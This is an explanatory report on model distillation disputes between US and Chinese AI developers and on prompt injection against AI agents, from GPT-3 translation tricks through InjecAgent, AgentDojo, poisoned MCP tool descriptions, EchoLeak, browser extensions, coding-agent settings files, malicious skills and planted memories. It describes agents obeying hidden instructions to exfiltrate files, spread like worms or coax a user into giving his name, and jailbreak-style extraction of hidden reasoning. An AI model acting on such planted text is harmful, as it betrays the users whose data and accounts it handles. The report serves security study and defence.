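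Lambert read Anthropic's numbers differently. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that they came from a small team. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax and estimated a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve post-training, since a comparable dataset for one of the Olmo models had 20 billion. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, so "negligible" may slightly understate their effect. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

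The best measurements of what a student model gains come from undisputed cases of distillation. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with full access to R1's reasoning. The table gives some of the scores Epoch AI collected. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
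| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. These savings vary too much between tests to be a good guide to general ability. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from broader evidence that distillation lets a developer approach the leading models' general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so on this estimate distillation would narrow the gap considerably without closing it.

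The main argument against the agencies' claim concerns reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a leading model's ability. In this stage a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model has to produce most of the attempts itself, because it needs to learn from its own mistakes, and producing them uses most of the computing power. A teacher's answers help before this stage by giving the student a "cold start", enough initial skill to solve some of the problems and learn from those successes.

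Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that even the cold start is optional. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with somewhat odd results. Millidge thinks the hard parts are building varied practice problems and scoring attempts reliably, and that another company's answers solve neither problem. If American models became unavailable, Chinese developers could pay human experts for example solutions, as American companies already do.

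Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to use the newest models as teachers and have sometimes done better with a smaller one. He expects distillation to matter most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and to matter less overall as reinforcement learning grows.

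Lambert and Millidge have both trained models, but they also have an interest in the outcome because both have worked on models that learn from distilled data. The cold start can still be valuable when a company uses reinforcement learning, because saving months matters in a fast-moving market even if the company could manage without the shortcut. Public evidence suggests that distillation is a substantial saving for some of the six companies, but it hasn't been shown to be the core of their work. US officials go further in private, and one told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

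Such claims are hard to settle, as the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to affect Kimi K3. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, again without publishing data that could test it. An outsider cannot settle the question by comparing the two models' scores, because good engineering and distillation can both raise them.

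### Attack, theft or abuse of access

Anthropic and other companies call these campaigns "distillation attacks". Lambert considers this a "horrible term" because it casts suspicion of crime on a technique that academics and small companies depend on. He objects to how the Chinese companies got the data, using false identities and prompts designed to expose reasoning that the provider meant to hide. He would call that jailbreaking or abuse. Anthropic also describes distillation itself as legitimate, so it and Lambert disagree less about the facts than about what a law or policy that used the term would cover.

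It is hard to draw a boundary around distillation because it can pass through several models. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to produce data for a small program that converts PDF files to text. The developer then converts a huge number of documents and trains a new language model on the resulting text. It isn't obvious whether that model counts as distilled from GPT.

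*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that "theft" fits the law even less well. Distillation doesn't copy a model's code, and US copyright doesn't protect text that an AI wrote without enough human authorship. Trade secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but any customer can obtain a model's ordinary answers. A trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July 2026. That point is now more contested. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the September advisory lists the extraction of reasoning among the companies' advanced tactics.

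Breaching terms of service is not normally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, but someone who returns under a false identity after a provider has cut off access might violate it. Sokhansanj therefore recommends that policy target fraudulent access instead of creating new property rights in what models write. This would also avoid penalising a researcher who openly uses a paid account to build a small model.

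### Altering and withholding answers

If a provider can't reliably identify distillers, it can try to make its answers less useful for training other models. Jiang tested nine defences of this kind. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. Each defence altered the answers before a 7-billion-parameter student trained on them, and Jiang tested the student on mathematics, programming and conversation.

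Only one of the 27 results showed substantial protection. Removing the teacher's working and leaving bare answers cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score was unaffected, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. Paraphrasing gave no useful protection, and the student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored slightly higher in mathematics (69.4%) than with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but had little effect on mathematics or programming.

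These results count against the agencies' advice to alter responses subtly, though they don't refute it. Jiang's student was already a capable model before the experiment, so some of its score didn't come from the teacher and no defence could have removed it. The two models also belonged to the same family, which may have made distillation easier. On the other hand, Jiang's simulated attacker was as simple as possible, asking each question once and training on every answer, whereas a real company could check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

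Libon and colleagues showed how much the type of attacker matters when testing antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words to harm a student's training. The original test had used a simple attacker. At settings that kept the teacher reasonably accurate, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. But the altered answers often contained repetitive passages that were easy to spot. Removing these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly and required no further queries.

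One proposed threat model for distillation has three parts. The query budget Q is the total number of calls to the API. The data budget D is the number of different prompts the attacker has. If Q is larger than D, the attacker can ask the same question several times and keep the best response. The interface profile P describes what the API accepts and returns, for example whether customers can write the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic used to allow this but removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A defence that works against one combination of Q, D and P may fail against another, so relying on it may give a company or regulator a false sense of security.

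Providers have concentrated on withholding their models' reasoning, the one approach that clearly worked in Jiang's test. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic does much the same. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises stronger measures that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Customers can no longer edit the conversation history in ways that expose reasoning, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A detection system looks for bulk extraction, and suspected distillers face lower limits, bans and charges for requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic reported that these measures reduced extractable reasoning by 90–99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

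It also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate work, and warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers adopted similar measures.

The restrictions seem to have had an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, says that Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that Z.AI relied on American models enough for their loss to disrupt its schedule. In the same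 week, the company released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model.

### Policy responses

Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. In April, a White House memorandum proposed that the government share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International. Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree among themselves, so Sokhansanj recommends a specific exemption for such cooperation. Also in April, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions against foreign distillers.

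The measure with the most immediate force is a Commerce Department licensing requirement, in effect since 19 November 2026, that restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced US computing power in data centres abroad. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because extracting a model's abilities at scale takes advanced chips. Lambert expects chip controls to do far more than attempts to stop distillation, because a banned company can find another route to an API much more easily than it can smuggle tens of thousands of processors.

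Some proposals would restrict the use of finished models. The Senate's draft defence budget law for 2027 would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from those models, including by distillation. Depending on how officials interpreted "substantially", this could affect American products such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Lambert fears that such rules would hurt Western academics and small companies most, because they rely on Chinese open-weight models and have no immediate substitute.

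Anthropic argues for strong action partly on safety grounds. It says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that releasing them openly would spread dangerous abilities. Sokhansanj accepts that this could justify stricter rules but wants government researchers to test the claim first, including by checking whether open-weight models already offer the same help.

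It is also uncertain whether cutting off access would keep Chinese companies behind for long. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that models built by distillation may not hold up as detection improves. The investor Kevin Xu, whom Lambert cites, argues by contrast that companies that can always copy the leaders may never learn the techniques needed to overtake them, and that losing access would force them to start learning.

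## Why agents obey text they were only meant to read, 2022 to 2024

An attacker may need only one email to misuse somebody's AI agent, whereas a company distilling a rival's model needs many accounts and queries. One email can be enough because language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only process. People first noticed this weakness in simple programs that translated text or replied to posts. It became much more serious when developers connected language models to mailboxes, bank accounts and other tools.

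### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages:

1. The software framework around the model puts together the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes this text, plans a next step and writes a tool call, in this case a request to fetch today's messages.
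3. The framework runs the call and adds the result, the text of the messages, to what the model has already received.
4. The model processes the longer text. It either writes another tool call, which sends the loop back to step 3, or writes its answer to the user.

Now suppose one of the messages comes from a stranger, who has added a passage below an ordinary enquiry telling the assistant to find the user's latest invoice and send it to an outside address. A human secretary would at most mention this request in the summary. The model may instead write a call to search for the invoice, another to send it, and then the summary. The framework runs both calls because they are valid, and the mail server accepts the outgoing message because it comes from the user's own account. If the summary leaves out the stranger's request, the user has no reason to suspect anything.

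The model can make this mistake because of the form in which it receives text. The framework joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the mail into one sequence of tokens, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token:

p(x<sub>n+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

A language model predicts a token from the text so far, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation. When an agent reads a stranger's email, the email becomes part of that sequence, and the agent's plans and tool calls are written as continuations of it. The formula for predicting the next token has no term for who wrote the earlier ones or whether that person may give orders.

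Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends, and they train the model to treat tool output as information rather than as a command. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which no software enforces.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a text affected how models internally represented its source more than the marker around it did. They put identical web text inside different markers and trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded the text. They then marked users' messages from real conversations as tool output. In four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text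 and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

The same researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send out a private file. Over 1,000 attempts, they kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group rated most like it. Some wordings may also work better for other reasons, so this correlation doesn't prove that confusion about the source explains every success. It does suggest why models that have learned to refuse familiar attacks can still fail against new ones.

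### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the request and write something else, and GPT-3 obeyed it, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for this kind of attack. He considered it a security problem because companies were already building products by pasting their customers' text into prewritten prompts.

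Later that week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker enters the hostile text as a user. It overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to block. The bot could only post replies, so the attack did little more than embarrass the start-up.

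### Instructions from third parties

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone other than the user can carry out a prompt injection attack, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for such attacks. The attacker can put instructions on a web page, in a social media post or in a software library and wait for a model to retrieve them, or can email them to the victim.

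To test this safely, the researchers built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and gave it only made-up content. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. In one test, a hostile email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so it could spread between assistants like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved hostile text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation, and then the attack took effect again.

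Researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text hidden from visitors on that page could redirect the chatbot. In one session, it asked a researcher posing as a journalist friendly questions until he gave a name, then offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The hidden text specified the goal but not how to persuade him. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a page.

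Greshake and colleagues demonstrated their attacks in individual sessions and did not measure how often the attacks worked. They used pages stored on their own computers to avoid exposing other people, so they did not show that a hostile page would turn up in a real search. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger programs. The hostile text was easy to write, however, and often worked on the first attempt. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft.

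### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a website looks up customers by putting a visitor's input directly into a SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and might make it delete the whole customer table.

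Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to look up, so a visitor who types a command gets the same result as one who types a name that isn't in the table.

In 2022 Willison hoped that language models would get separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable. A few days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to defeat SQL injection but had no reliable way to stop prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that securing separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

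Agents obey text they were only meant to read because a language model processes instructions and data in the same way, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep the two apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all its input. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give priority to instructions or try to detect attacks, but these measures add a distinction that the model does not inherently make. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

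He also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those sites had defenses against it. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of breaches.

The two problems also differ in what people want the software to do. A website never needs to carry out a command that a visitor types into the name field, but people do ask assistants to act on what they read. An assistant asked to pay a bill stored in a file, for example, has to take the amount and account number from that file. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn, a 2026 test for agents, deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data would resist injection but fail at some legitimate tasks.

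Some researchers have nonetheless tried to build the missing separation into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) described the lack of this separation as a basic safety gap compared with other areas of computing. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed how a model represents data. A model normally turns a token into the same list of numbers wherever the token appears. ASIDE takes the numbers for each data token in pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The model can then distinguish data from instructions starting at its first layer.

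The researchers applied ASIDE to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, without training them specifically to resist attacks. The average success rate of indirect injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test but only from 45% to 36% on another, which suggests that the design of current models is part of the problem. However, the model still has to learn what the rotation means, and nothing prevents it from acting on a rotated token. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which text is data, as the developer of an email program would.

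### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program with greater access rights than their own into misusing those rights. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also choose a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

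Hardy explains that the compiler had the company's permission to write statistics and the customer's permission to write debugging information, but could not indicate which permission it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would use the company's capability for the statistics and one supplied by the customer for the debugging information. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

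The email assistant in the earlier example is also a confused deputy, because it acts for the stranger using the user's right to read and send mail. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here. The compiler wrote two kinds of output for distinct purposes, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. In a language model, the user's request and the stranger's text both influence the same prediction, and the resulting tool call doesn't show whose instructions it follows. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what an attacker could gain by confusing one.

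### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

In 2024 two groups began to measure how often agents followed injected instructions. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests, such as finding reviews of a dentist, with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions harmed the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking a door. The other 32 stole data by having the agent fetch private information and email it to the attacker.

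Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents and excluded unusable outputs from the success rates. An agent built on GPT-4, which learned about its tools only from its prompt, carried out the attack in 23.6% of cases. This rose to 47.0% when the researchers added a standard sentence before the instruction, telling the agent to disregard everything else. A similar agent built on Meta's Llama 2 70B carried out 86.9% of the attacks even without that sentence. Agents built on versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to use tools carried out only 6.6% and 3.8%. When data theft failed, the agent usually had not fetched the private data. Once the GPT-4 agent without this fine-tuning had fetched the data, it sent it on in 97.7% of cases.

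The test was simpler than real use. Each case began after the agent had fetched the hostile text, and the field the attacker controlled contained only the instruction. The attack success rate didn't depend on whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that refused every request would have looked perfectly safe.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, had agents carry out whole tasks in four simulated environments. They paired each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment:

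| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has three main measures: the share of user tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker's goal is reached. Ordinary programs check the results, for example by looking for a new payment in the simulated bank. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the hostile text might have misled it too. These are some of their results:

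| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.95% |

The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. A low success rate can therefore reflect incompetence instead of resistance. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It did almost as well as GPT-4o on ordinary tasks, but attacks against it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

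The results also depended heavily on the task and the wording. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. One travel attack, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal information, never succeeded. Three simpler wordings, including the one from InjecAgent, each worked on GPT-4o less than 6% of the time, so a low score against one fixed wording is weak evidence that an agent is secure.

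Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. The 2024 scores are out of date because developers have trained newer models to resist such attacks.

### From bad text to harmful actions

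A chatbot without tools can only produce text, and if its user enters the hostile instruction, often only that user sees the result. Indirect injection can do more harm, even without tools. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the applicant. The recruiter gets a bad recommendation but can still read the CV. A search chatbot can recommend a malicious link, as Bing Chat did in the 2023 tests, but the user still has to click it.

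An agent with access to tools can do harm itself before anyone checks its output. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. A hostile message sent to an assistant that only reads mail can only distort its summary, but if the assistant can also send and delete mail, the message can make it leak or destroy the mailbox's contents. From 2025, such attacks also reached agents that people were using for real work.

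In one AgentDojo experiment, GPT-4o had to choose the tools it needed for the user's request before reading any outside text, and it could not use any others afterwards. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read them but not send any. Limiting access to tools in this way reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, although the model was no better at separating instructions from data.

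This restriction has limits, because some agents can't select all their tools in advance. In 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack. For instance, a user who asks an assistant to reply to messages has to let it send mail. Some attacks don't require a tool. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, hidden text in one hotel's listing can make the agent recommend that hotel.

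## Attacks on deployed agents through tools, memory and add-ons, 2025 to 2026

Early tests of indirect prompt injection usually put the hostile text in a page or message that the agent read for its current task. By 2025 people had connected agents to tools written by strangers and given them long-term memory, add-ons and other agents to work with. An attacker can use any of these, and planted content may take effect weeks later.

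Evidence for such attacks comes in three grades. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works in a setting the researchers built. A disclosed flaw is a weakness researchers found in a product people were using, with no sign that anyone had exploited it. The strongest evidence is a confirmed victim, a person or organisation attacked outside any test.

### From planting to triggering

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack on an agent into six stages:

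1. Insertion: the attacker puts misleading content somewhere an agent may find it, such as a web page, a tool description or a stored memory.
2. Exposure and selection: the agent comes across the content while browsing, searching or choosing a tool.
3. Interpretation and planning: the model treats the content as an instruction, as evidence or as a sign of authority.
4. Activation and action: the content leads to a harmful action, such as sending a file.
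5. Persistence and propagation: the influence survives in memory or installed software, or spreads to other agents.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: defenders notice the attack, limit the damage and clean up.

Suppose an assistant summarises a web page in March, and hidden text on the page makes it save a note that a supplier's bank details have changed. In June, the user asks the assistant to pay that supplier, and it retrieves the note and pays the wrong account. A check of either session alone could miss the attack, because the stranger's text appears only in the March session and the harmful payment only in the June one. In this example, persistence comes before the harmful action, so the stages don't always follow the listed order.

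In the literature that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 31 of 34 attacks on memory and retrieved documents take effect only when the agent later recalls the planted content, while 52 of 57 prompt injection attacks take effect as soon as the agent processes the hostile text. Common tests cover immediate attacks much better than delayed ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks that persist across sessions.

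Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the 284 distinct attacks they found in 98 sources into eight classes. The largest class includes attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

| Class of attack | Distinct attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the actions they allow | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 | 38 |
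| Add-on skills and software supply chains | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Agents that write code or operate a computer | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 |
| Messages between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Goals and planning | 11 | 4 |

Some sources describe attacks of several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that these numbers measure how often attacks appear in the literature, not how common or severe they are in practice. The counts also depend on judgement about where one attack ends and another begins, so the difference between 70 and 57 means little. Two people who coded the sources separately listed 280 and 251 attacks, and only 164 entries appeared on both lists before they settled their differences.

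### Tool descriptions

An agent chooses tools based on descriptions written by the tools' developers. With MCP, a user can connect an agent to a server run by someone else, which supplies both the tools and their descriptions. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* demonstrated an attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent, through these descriptions.

The malicious tool appeared to add two numbers. Its description also included instructions for the model to read files containing passwords and keys and pass their contents to the tool. The model received the whole description, but users normally saw only a simplified version. Cursor showed an approval window before it called the tool, but the window did not show the stolen data.

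In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool as well as the malicious server. The description of that server's adding tool changed how the agent used the email tool, so emails went to the attacker even when the user named someone else. The agent didn't need to call the malicious tool, so a list of the tools it used would not have revealed the attack.

Invariant Labs proposed showing users the full tool descriptions, locking each tool to an approved version, and controlling how data flows between servers. Locking the version guards against a server changing a description after the user has approved it, but doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start and nobody read it closely. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, demonstrated the attack in a laboratory and did not measure how often it worked.

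Many real MCP servers are poorly secured, even if few are malicious. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from another security company, reports security weaknesses in 40% of the 10,000 servers reviewed.

### Workplace assistants

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider steal internal files by sending an email, without a malicious tool. Copilot can draw on a worker's mail, files and chats. When it later processed the mailbox, it could follow instructions hidden in the email and send the files to the attacker. The worker did not have to open the email or click on anything.

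The security blog Hive Security reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for EchoLeak and describes it as the first "zero-click" prompt injection demonstrated on an AI system in production. The attack relied on a combination of ordinary features in Copilot, which processed strangers' text together with confidential files and could send data out of the company in its answers.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to install an update, and said it had no evidence that the flaw had been exploited. EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the Cursor demonstration in one respect, because the attacker needed only the victim's email address and did not have to persuade anyone to connect a new tool.

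### Browser extensions

An agent in a web browser can act in any account the user is signed in to, and it shares the browser with extensions from other developers. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX showed that an extension with no special permissions could send instructions to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

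The Hacker News (2026) reported that this closed only part of the gap. Another security firm, Manifold Security, found that a second extension could still start the nine tasks if it could run a script on Claude's website. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click there came from a person or a script. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

By default the user still had to approve the task. If the user had let Claude act without asking, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 with approval required and 9.6 without it.

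The flaw in this case was a confused deputy problem in ordinary software, and it was the same whichever Claude model the user chose. The instructions in the nine tasks were Anthropic's own and the attacker injected no text, so training a model to ignore hostile instructions would not have helped.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem from LayerX's report. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was still in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July. Manifold said that one line of code would reject false clicks. Hexnode (2026), a device management company, noted that nobody had publicly reported real exploitation by 16 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August.

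Later research suggests the problem extends beyond one product. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes September research on manipulating agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension.

In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension could run code on a desktop computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an agent on that computer. The computer only had to be signed in to the same Claude account, so a malicious extension in an employee's home browser could reach a work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, who works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, argues that other Claude features share the design.

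### Coding agents and their packages

Coding agents run commands on developers' computers, which may hold source code and the keys to company systems. They also load settings files from any project they open. Check Point Research found that attackers could use these files to exploit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One flaw let a project's settings run an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code opened the project. Another could redirect the agent's connection through the attacker's server and expose the developer's access keys.

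Anthropic has patched both disclosed flaws. Check Point warns that several other coding agents also trust project files automatically. When an agent acts on the settings files in a downloaded project, opening the project can be enough to trigger an attack. Developers once regarded such files as harmless until they chose to run something.

Confirmed victims were hit by worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one system to the next. In November 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm compromised hundreds of widely used software packages and tens of thousands of code repositories, stealing login credentials as it spread through companies' automated build systems. After its code became public in May 2026, a copycat campaign called Megalodon hit more than 5,500 repositories in one afternoon. According to Check Point, its malware also planted itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools to survive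 a restart.

These worms are an older kind of attack on the software supply chain, and they could spread without manipulating a language model. Coding agents give them a new place to hide and new credentials to steal. Besides updating the infected package, the victim has to replace every stolen key and check the agent's settings.

Coding agents can also expose secrets without any attacker. Claude Code keeps a local file of the commands a developer has approved, and those commands may include passwords or keys. Check Point scanned about 46,500 published packages and found that 428 included this file by accident. Roughly 33 of those files, about one in 13, contained credentials that still worked.

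### Add-on skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with code, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Users download skills from online stores. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed 44 malicious skills in a store for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Check Point Research reports more than 12,500 downloads, each of which installed a program that stole credentials.

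According to that account, ClawHavoc had confirmed victims, but the download count does not show how many people were affected. One user may have downloaded several of the skills, and researchers and automated systems download them too. A store can remove a malicious skill once someone reports it, but users who have already installed it still need to delete it and change their passwords.

Checking skills in advance is hard. Malware scanners look for suspicious code, but a skill can misdirect an agent in plain English. Truong-Le and colleagues add that a skill may rely on other files or remote services that change after it is reviewed. A digital signature shows who published the skill and that nobody has altered it, but the publisher may be the attacker.

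Carelessness makes deliberate attacks harder to spot. Check Point examined 221 OpenClaw skills and found that 70% requested more credentials than they needed and 43% contained patterns that could let an attacker run commands. If most non-malicious skills request excessive credentials, such requests do little to help identify malicious ones.

### Stored memory

Ordinary businesses were behind the clearest public case of attempts to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to plant memories. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products.

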